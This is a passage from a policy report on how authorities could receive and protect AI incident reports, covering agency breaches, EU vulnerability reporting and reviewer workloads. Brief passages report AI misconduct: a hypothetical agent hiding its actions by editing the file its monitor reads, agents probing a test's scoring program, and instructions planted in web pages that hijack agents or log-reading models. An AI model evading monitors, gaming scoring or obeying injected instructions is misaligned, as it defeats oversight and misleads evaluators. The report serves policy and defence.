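Incident reports add another danger because they may describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed. In the hypothetical case of the research agent, the developer would tell three states that an agent could hide its actions by editing the file its monitor reads. Until the developer fixed the monitor, anyone who stole that report would have a good idea how to hide an agent's actions from it. Some real reports have been sent with very little protection, such as OpenAI's email to a public inbox about the Medicare breach.

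### Three breaches at American agencies

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. On 8 April 2025 it told Congress that an intruder had used an administrator-level account to read its staff's emails and attachments. The hackers spied on more than 100 accounts for over a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack* puts the number of emails at more than 150,000 and says banks routinely wrote to the regulator about their finances, cybersecurity and vulnerability assessments.

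Microsoft, which hosted the mailboxes, noticed the unusual activity in February 2025 and alerted the OCC. The agency told bank chief executives in a letter that it had disabled the account, reset all the login credentials in its Microsoft system, and tightened its oversight of the contractor-run email service (OCC, 2025). Even so, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending it information electronically. The OCC could still legally demand the information, but its examiners had to work out with individual banks how to exchange it safely.

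The OCC also had purpose-built systems for receiving banks' files, and it ordered a review of them, but the intruder had found a lot of information in ordinary email. Similarly, an AI authority could build a very secure portal for receiving reports, and an intruder could still get their contents if officials discussed them by email.

From 23 to 26 January 2024, an intruder attacked an online tool run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises American organisations on preventing computer break-ins. Chemical plants had used the tool to submit details of their dangerous chemicals, weak points and security plans, along with the names of people who needed terrorism checks. The intruder got into a remote-access device made by Ivanti and installed a program that could run commands on it.

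CISA took the tool offline on 26 January. It found no evidence that the intruder had got beyond the device or copied any data, but it couldn't rule out improper access. In June it wrote to companies that might have submitted information between June 2007 and July 2023 (CISA, 2024). In January the tool still held up to 16 years of submissions, six months after the programme's legal authority had expired.

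The third breach was of EDGAR, the system through which companies file financial reports with the SEC. In 2016 a Ukrainian hacker got around its login controls and took "test files", which companies could submit to check that EDGAR would accept their real filings. Some of these files contained real, unpublished earnings. According to SEC (2019), traders used the stolen files to trade before at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million.

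The SEC's chairman, Clayton (2017), told the Senate that the hacker had exploited a defect in EDGAR's custom software. JD Supra's *Bridging the Week* (2019) points out that the SEC shut the hacker out by accident in October 2016, when its staff patched the software in response to a different attack. Clayton heard about the intrusion only in August 2017, and the public heard in September. Commissioner Piwowar (2017) wrote in *Statement on Cybersecurity* that he had also only just learned of it.

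The SEC later removed filers' Social Security numbers and birth dates from EDGAR, as Financial Planning's *SEC outlines cybersecurity changes after probe of EDGAR hack* reports. The test files also suggest that companies should use invented conversations when they test their connection to an authority before an AI log reporting system starts.

### The EU's platform for security flaws

The EU now runs a central channel for reports about security flaws that may still be unfixed. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software products. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and "actively exploited vulnerabilities", meaning flaws that reliable evidence shows an attacker has used. They report through the Single Reporting Platform, which the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, built and operates.

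*ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) describes the reporting stages. A manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event and a fuller notification, with an initial assessment, within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation becoming available. For a severe incident, it is due one month after the 72-hour notification.

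The report goes to a national incident response team, usually in the country where the manufacturer makes most of its security decisions. ENISA normally gets a copy at the same time, and the national team forwards the report to its counterparts wherever the product is sold. News of one unpatched flaw could therefore reach teams in all 27 member states.

Security experts objected to this while the law was still a draft. EFF joined 56 of them, from organisations such as Google, Panasonic and Citizen Lab, in an open letter in October 2023. The text, in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), makes several arguments:

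- dozens of agencies would have access to a real-time database of unpatched flaws, which would attract attackers, and the agencies couldn't use it to protect anyone;
- governments might use the flaws for spying;
- a skilled person can often reconstruct a flaw just from knowing that it exists;
- manufacturers might become less willing to hear from outside researchers if each disclosure set off a round of government notifications.

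The experts wanted the EU to drop the reporting duty or require reports only after a fix was public. They also wanted a ban on using reported flaws for intelligence or attacks.

Letting manufacturers fix a flaw before reporting it would have made the database much less dangerous, but authorities would have learned about some attacks only after they were over. The duty covers flaws that at least one attacker is already using, so an early warning may let a response team protect other targets. The case for early reporting is weaker when only the manufacturer and a researcher know about the flaw. An AI law could likewise require a quick report once someone has exploited a weakness in a safeguard, and allow more time if the developer found the weakness in a test.

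Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline but restricted how reports are shared onward. The national team that first receives a report may delay forwarding it, particularly if the manufacturer asks. The European Commission's *Terms and conditions for applying cybersecurity-related grounds* (2026) permits a delay when the information is especially sensitive or when the platform itself has suffered a security incident. In the most exceptional cases, ENISA receives only part of the report at first.

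A manufacturer can't insist on a delay. cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA's New Guidance Confirms the Disclosure Delay Is for Vulnerabilities Only* (2026) stresses that the national team decides, and that the option to delay doesn't cover severe incidents. The delay rules also don't address the experts' fear of spying, because the first country always gets the report.

The platform opened on time but with limited functions. Other software can't yet submit reports automatically, so manufacturers have to fill in a web form in English. This is workable for occasional incidents but not for a continuous feed of logs. The platform will accept voluntary reports, including reports of near misses, in a later phase.

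In October, ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) acknowledged that the platform's on-screen countdown could show a 72-hour notification as overdue too early. If the platform goes down, manufacturers must file when it returns, though they can contact their national team directly in the meantime. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, nothing in the law pauses the deadlines during an outage. ENISA's first report on trends isn't due until September 2028, so there is little public evidence yet of whether manufacturers' reports have prevented attacks.

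### Protecting an AI reporting channel

The company and the authority should each prove their identity before any data moves. In mutual authentication, each side holds a digital certificate and a matching secret key, and the connection fails unless both prove they hold the right key. The EU platform uses personal accounts with a second login step. National teams then check that the account holder represents the manufacturer, but someone can file up to 20 reports before that check becomes compulsory. This allowance keeps paperwork from delaying an urgent warning, but an impostor could use it to file false reports about a competitor.

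Companies also need to know that a request really comes from the authority. In 2021 Apple and Meta gave user data to hackers who had forged emergency requests from the police.

A log from a genuine sender can still contain an attack. If an attacker hijacked an agent by hiding instructions in a web page, the agent's log will probably contain those instructions. An AI model that the authority uses to read the log might follow them. The authority should therefore run such a model without internet access or permission to change records.

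Encryption protects the data on its way to the authority and in storage. In the chemical-plant case, according to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, the agency had encrypted all the files and hidden the keys from the type of access the intruder had. Encrypted storage would probably not have protected the OCC's emails, because the mail system decrypts messages for any account with permission to read them. An AI company could encrypt each report so that only a key on a separate, offline computer could open it. A hacker who took over the receiving server could then not read the reports.

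Sending less detail reduces the damage if the other defences fail. An early warning could state the model version, the type of behaviour and its severity, and leave out the exact prompt that defeats a safeguard until the developer has fixed the safeguard. A skilled attacker might still work out the rest, as the experts warned. Collecting too little can also make it harder to warn people after a breach. CISA had never collected addresses for the people it checked for terrorist ties, so it had to ask the chemical plants to warn them.

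Raw logs can stay with the company, as Brömme recommends, while the authority holds only their hashes. A thief who broke into the authority would learn nothing from the hashes. But a hash can't restore a lost log, so the company has to protect its copy from intruders and from its own agents.

Separate keys limit what one theft can expose. If 50 companies each used a new key every month, there would be 600 keys a year, and a stolen key would open only one company's reports for one month. An authority can also split a key among three officials so that any two can use it together but none can use it alone. Brömme discusses a similar technique for signatures and cautions that it depends on the holders being independent. Splitting the key would add little protection if one administrator controlled all three officials' computers.

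Short retention would have helped CISA most, because deleting old submissions would have left far fewer at risk. An AI authority could delete log extracts when it closes a case and keep the hashes for years. However, some cases take a long time. If the authority suspects that a recruitment system discriminates, it may need to compare several years of scores, so it should be able to extend the retention period if it states a reason.

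The authority should also record which officials open which files. The OCC could tell which messages and attachments the intruder had accessed, so it was able to promise to notify any bank whose information the intruder had seen. Someone also has to watch these records. Software could raise an alarm if one account opened reports from 40 companies in an hour, and a tamper-evident log would make it harder for an intruder with administrator rights to hide the evidence.

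After a breach, the authority should have to tell the companies whose reports it held. A developer that learns of the breach quickly can speed up a repair or change a stolen password. CISA sent its notification letters almost five months after the intrusion and about three months after the first press report, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. The EU platform's rules require ENISA to inform the national response teams and the Commission about a security incident, but its guidance mentions no duty to inform manufacturers. The law gives manufacturers 24 hours to send a first warning, and it could reasonably set the same deadline for ENISA to inform them of a breach.

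### A central store or company vaults?

An authority can keep everything in its own central store or, like the Dutch gambling regulator, fetch records from vaults that the companies maintain.

| Defence | Central store | Company-held vaults |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | One login system to build and test | The authority needs access to every vault |
| Encryption | One standard for all the data | Quality varies unless the law sets a standard |
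| Sending less | The authority holds everything that companies send | The authority copies only what it needs |
| Raw logs | Many companies' logs in one place | Logs stay apart, but the company can tamper with them |
| Separate keys | The authority has to design them in | Each company can have its own |
| Short retention | The authority can delete on one schedule | The authority must check that each company deletes |
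| Records of who looked | One set of records to watch | Companies can see what officials open, which may alert a suspect |
| Warning after a breach | Possibly every company | Usually one company, which must also tell the authority |

Vaults are safer than a central store against a single large theft, but only if the authority's own access is secure. If one official's login opened every vault, someone who stole that login could do as much damage as by breaking into a central store. A vault is also easier to break into if the company that keeps it has weak security. A frontier developer can afford a good security team, but the lamp shop's software supplier may not have one.

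For AI, it seems best to split storage between the authority and the companies. The authority would hold short incident reports and hashes, the companies would keep the raw logs, and officials would need separate approval to open each log store. This wouldn't work well if the authority needed a live feed from every company, which is another reason to limit any such feed to counts or simple records of tool calls.

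### The authority's legal duties

The EU AI Act puts security duties on the authorities that receive logs as well as on the companies that send them. Article 78 requires authorities to have "adequate and effective" cybersecurity measures for the information they obtain, and Article 70 requires national authorities to maintain an adequate level of cybersecurity generally. Neither article requires an authority to tell a provider when someone steals its logs. The GDPR requires notification after some breaches of personal data, but a stolen system prompt usually contains no personal data.

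California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to take "all necessary precautions" to protect reports about developers' internal use of their models, and to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. These protections would probably cover the research agent's case but might not cover a report about a public chatbot. The three states' public-records exemptions prevent journalists from obtaining reports through records requests, but they don't protect the reports from hackers.

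The Federal Information Security Modernization Act requires federal agencies to secure their systems and to notify Congress of major incidents. It would apply to the reporting system that the White House task force is planning if a federal agency ran it. The OCC was already subject to the act when hackers were reading its email.

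## Can authorities use what they receive?

A secure channel is of little use if the authority can't find the serious cases in what it receives. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the AI Office unit responsible for using the EU's powers over general-purpose models had 36 people when those powers took effect in August 2026. A team of that size could carefully read a few dozen incident reports a year, but not a continuous feed, even with good software to flag suspicious entries.

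### A billion tasks a day

Suppose AI companies sent an authority the logs of one billion tasks a day, fewer than half the number of prompts ChatGPT alone received in mid-2025. The calculation below uses invented but fairly generous assumptions:

- one task in a million is a serious case, which makes 1,000 a day;
- the authority's software flags 90% of the serious cases;
- the software also wrongly flags one harmless task in 1,000;
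- a reviewer can check 50 flags a day, at just under ten minutes each.

The software would then flag 900 serious cases and about a million harmless tasks. The share of flags that are genuine is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of tasks that are serious, d is the share of serious cases the software detects, and f is the false-alarm rate. With these figures, the result is 0.09%, or about one flag in 1,100. The authority would need 20,000 reviewers on duty every day, and each would find a genuine case about once a month. People who see so few genuine cases tend to stop looking carefully.

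The false-alarm rate matters far more than any other property of the software:

| Harmless tasks wrongly flagged | Flags a day | Genuine flags | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | 1 in 11,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 1 in 1,100 | 20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,900 | 1 in 112 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,900 | 1 in 12 | 218 |
| 1 in a million | 1,900 | About 1 in 2 | 38 |

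Only the last row gives a number of reviewers close to the size of the EU's team. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would add only 100 flags a day, enough work for two more reviewers. Current software has a much higher false-alarm rate than the one in the last row, at least for difficult judgements. KNOX, for example, wrongly blocked at least 4% of lawful disclosures in its tests. Those cases were harder than most everyday tasks, but a 4% false-alarm rate on a billion tasks would require 800,000 reviewers.

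Checking only for breaches of clear rules, such as tool calls without permission, would produce fewer false alarms. It would also help to group related actions, and the 17,000 actions against Hugging Face should reach a reviewer as one case.

### How investigators use banks' reports

American banks must report customers whose transactions look suspicious. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects these reports, received 4.8 million of them in fiscal year 2025, or about 13,000 a day, plus 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) also records about 540 analytical reports that the bureau supplied to police and other users, or about one for every 9,000 suspicious-activity reports.

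Authorities use the reports mostly by searching them. FinCEN gives 464 agencies access to its search tool, and some federal agencies also search the data through their own systems. Together they ran 63.9 million searches that year. Of the cases that the tax authority's criminal investigators opened, 88.6% had at least one bank or cash report about the main suspect, but only 11.7% began with one. The reports therefore seem to help much more with investigating known suspects than with finding new ones. The 88.6% figure may overstate their value, because some of those reports may have contained nothing useful to investigators.

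An AI authority could use logs in the same way. Once Hugging Face had announced its breach, officials could have asked developers to search their logs for agents that had contacted its servers. The developers would have known what to look for, so they would have had far fewer false alarms. This kind of search requires companies to keep their logs, but not to send authorities a feed.

Law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to access only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023, according to GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The comparable share for suspicious-activity reports is less clear. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) describes an earlier GAO finding that police and prosecutors gave FinCEN little information about how they used the reports or what difference the reports made. Without that information, FinCEN can't tell banks which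 reports are worth writing.

Banks also have a reason to report too much, since a missed case can bring a large fine while an unnecessary report costs them little. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, showed mathematically that excessive fines can lead banks to report customers they barely suspect, so the authority receives more reports but learns less from them. Takáts suggested lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

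Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspections led to more reports, particularly when the authority then took some kind of action, and the increase wasn't limited to poor-quality reports. Reducing unnecessary reports may also weaken deterrence. In the model in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022), a more accurate reporting system can deter less crime than a less accurate one.

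In October 2025, American regulators issued guidance meant to help banks avoid filing unnecessary suspicious activity reports, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*. Over-reporting could be worse with AI companies, because their models could write thousands of plausible reports at almost no cost. If a law heavily punished every missed incident but accepted any number of weak reports, a developer might forward every flag its software raised.

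Reports can have some effect even if officials read few of them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a study of state laws that required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average, possibly because companies became more careful when they knew they would have to report.

### Medical devices and aviation

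The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives more than two million reports a year about medical devices that may have malfunctioned or hurt someone. By one estimate, 90% are reports that manufacturers are legally required to file. A report doesn't prove that the device caused the harm, and the database can't give injury rates, for the same reason that NHTSA's reports can't give crash rates.

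For years the FDA handled part of this volume by letting manufacturers file some problems in bulk summaries, which it left out of the public database. In 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that the database had received 84 reports about surgical staplers in 2016, while manufacturers had reported nearly 10,000 malfunctions through the summaries. The FDA then ended the programme and released the data. An AI authority could also accept summaries of minor incidents, but it should count those incidents in its published totals.

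According to CSET, voluntary reporting in American healthcare left out many incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare.

Aviation is the most favourable example. NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation workers has received more than two million reports since it began in the 1970s, or roughly 40,000 a year. A trained professional wrote each report after noticing a problem, so NASA's analysts start with much better material than a stream of automatic flags. The system has benefited from the legal protection it offers and from being run by an agency that doesn't regulate airlines. The aviation regulator also involved the industry early in designing it, and NASA regularly sends out warnings based on the reports, so people can see that reporting achieves something.

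American railways tried to copy aviation's incident reporting system and mostly failed. NASA runs both systems, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought the system was ineffective. AI developers may be equally reluctant, since they compete fiercely and have few unions to help run such a scheme. The small number of frontier developers would keep the volume of reports manageable. One healthcare estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. If the same ratio applied to AI and developers had ten harmful incidents a year, they would report up to 3,000 near misses, or about 12 each working day, which a few specialists could read.

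### What staff and money do authorities have?

| Authority | Staff | Annual budget | Incident reports received |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 36 in the unit enforcing the rules on frontier models | No public figure for the unit | No public count |
| US centre for AI standards, formerly CAISI | No current public figure | $10 million | No public count, and no law requires developers to report to it |
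| California's Office of Emergency Services | No public figure for AI work | No public figure for AI work | No public count; first annual summary due in 2027 |

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a slightly higher figure for the EU from a September *New York Times* report, about 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030. The small team has moved fairly quickly. It made its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

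National authorities, which will receive most reports about high-risk systems, are less prepared. Member states had until August 2025 to name their contact point for market surveillance, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by the Chinese journalist 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

The American centre recently changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead the centre to alter or play down its findings, while others think the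 arrangement could bring it more money. In June a House committee approved a bill to give the centre a basis in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

California is still deciding how to triage information about AI incidents, which Ziosi (2026) lists in *Trust but Verify* as one of the design choices the state faces. The workload may also grow, as the Governor of California announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight.

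An authority can accept incident reports without thousands of employees. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that governments can start small and expand a reporting system without massive new spending. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) adds that existing regulators may already have the powers to deal with many of the problems that reports reveal. An equality body, for instance, knows more about discriminatory hiring than a new AI office would. These arguments are convincing for reports about particular events, but much less so for a feed of logs from a billion tasks.

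### Reducing the workload

Automated triage could sharply reduce the number of reviewers needed. In the example with a million false flags a day, suppose a second program discarded 99% of them and kept 90% of the genuine ones. About 10,800 flags would remain, which 216 people could check. But the two programs together would miss 190 of the 1,000 serious cases. The calculation also assumes that the programs make different mistakes, and two AI models trained on similar material may both miss the same thing.

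Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, had two language models from different laboratories independently classify some 1,400 reported AI incidents under rules fixed in advance. An authority could take the same precaution and have people check some of the flags the models discard.

Random sampling works well for measuring common problems. Forty reviewers could read 10,000 randomly chosen tasks in a five-day week. If a problem affected 1% of all tasks, their estimate would usually fall between 0.8% and 1.2%. But if a problem affected one task in a million, they could expect to see a case only about once every two years.

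A common format would make both methods work better and help officials recognise when two reports describe the same event. It shouldn't include every field that someone might want. GAO found that banks struggled to complete some fields in the cash reports, and that police seldom used those fields. Companies also need to know where to send a report. The US Coast Guard runs a single contact point for oil spills, railway accidents and other emergencies, and passes each report to the right agency. A similar office could spare an AI developer from working out which authority to notify first.

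The worst cases need a proper investigation, which takes far more work, but there are few of them. CSET recommends an independent agency to find the root causes of these cases and advise on safety. The usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes but can't punish anyone. Companies cooperate partly because taking part gives them access to information about the crash. An AI board would also need the legal power to obtain logs, because a developer with a lawsuit pending may not volunteer them.

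Authorities could also share the work across borders. Financial intelligence units in 182 jurisdictions exchange information through the Egmont Group. In 2025 FinCEN, the US unit, received 1,131 requests from foreign units and sent 1,115 responses. It also received 888 unsolicited disclosures. These numbers are small compared with the 4.8 million reports in its database, because the units exchange what matters to a particular case. Speed can make such exchanges much more valuable. Victims reported $362.6 million in stolen funds to FinCEN's rapid response programme that year, and foreign partners and others froze half of it.

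A network of AI authorities could have warned Australia about the Medicare breach if another authority had heard of it first. The network would need confidentiality agreements and a contact in each country who answered urgent messages. Uuk reports that Finland, Norway and 20 other countries want an international body to monitor AI safety, and that the EU supports them. The United States opposes international regulation, which is a serious obstacle because so many frontier developers are American.

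### Do evaluators inside companies learn more than a data feed?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier developers. Perez notes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. The SAFE AI Act would require government evaluators.

People on site can ask why a test was set up as it was, notice that nobody logs a particular tool, and request records that no law lists. The Hugging Face investigation shows how much such access can add. According to Perez, the first public account described a single system that strayed while pursuing its test objective. Later reports from OpenAI and from METR and Redwood Research replaced that account. The outside researchers found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and concluded that they had mainly been trying to understand how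 the scoring program worked rather than steal the answers.

But the researchers relied on logs to reach that conclusion. An authority could have received the same 70,000 messages through a feed, though its officials might not have understood them without knowing how the test worked. Equally, an evaluator at OpenAI in July would have learned little about the agents' plans if the company hadn't recorded their messages.

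Supervisors can miss problems even when they work inside the company they supervise. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its London office, although dozens of examiners from the OCC, a US bank regulator, worked inside the bank. Senate investigators later found that the bank had left data on the trades out of its regular reports, and that the examiners had failed to follow up on warning signs. A complete feed of the bank's positions would have shown the trades growing, but the examiners would have had to monitor it to notice.

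Evaluators may also grow too close to the company. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred too readily to the banks where they were stationed. The risk may be greater in AI, where few people have the necessary skills and developers pay far more than governments. People already move between government and developers. Of those who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third now works for California's Office of Emergency Services.

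The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at American nuclear plants, limits this risk by moving them to another site after a set number of years. An AI authority could do the same, pay the evaluators itself, and bar them from joining the company for a period afterwards. Colleagues outside the company should be able to check the evaluators' conclusions against the logs.

No study directly compares on-site AI evaluators with a data feed. The Italian research on bank inspections comes closest, and it suggests that visits improve what companies report, so the two methods can reinforce each other. At a frontier developer, evaluators with access to stored logs would probably learn more than officials reading a feed. The evaluators could still miss an event on a server they didn't know about, or one that happened while they were examining something else. Placing four evaluators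 at each of five developers would take 20 people, more than half the EU's present unit. The same approach could never cover the thousands of companies that sell or use recruitment software.

### What does reporting cost smaller companies?

Much of the cost of reporting is fixed. A company has to build the logging software, train someone to recognise an incident, and pay for legal advice, whether it has a hundred customers or a million. If this cost €50,000 a year, it would take 2.5% of annual sales at a recruitment-software company that sells €2 million, but 0.01% at a company that sells €500 million.

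Banks show a similar pattern. In a review of 11 banks, GAO found that complying with the reporting law and related rules cost each of the three smallest about 2% of its operating expenses in 2018, compared with less than 1% at each of the three largest. Filing reports made up an average of 28% of compliance costs, slightly less than checking customers' identities, according to regreport.info's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020). Simplifying the form alone would therefore save a small company only part of the expense.

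The American frontier laws largely avoid this problem because few companies can afford to train the models they cover. The EU AI Act also applies to small providers of high-risk systems. It sets lower maximum fines for them, but this doesn't reduce the cost of complying. Authorities could help by supplying free logging software and a reporting form that a small company can fill in without a lawyer.

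Lawmakers could also raise the threshold for reporting. FinCEN estimated that doubling the dollar thresholds would have cut banks' 2018 cash reports by 65% and suspicious-activity reports by 21%, but police forces feared losing evidence. An AI company's size is a poor guide to the harm it can cause. A provider with ten employees may sell a system that ranks applicants for hundreds of employers, so an exemption should depend on how many people the system affects as well as the provider's revenue.
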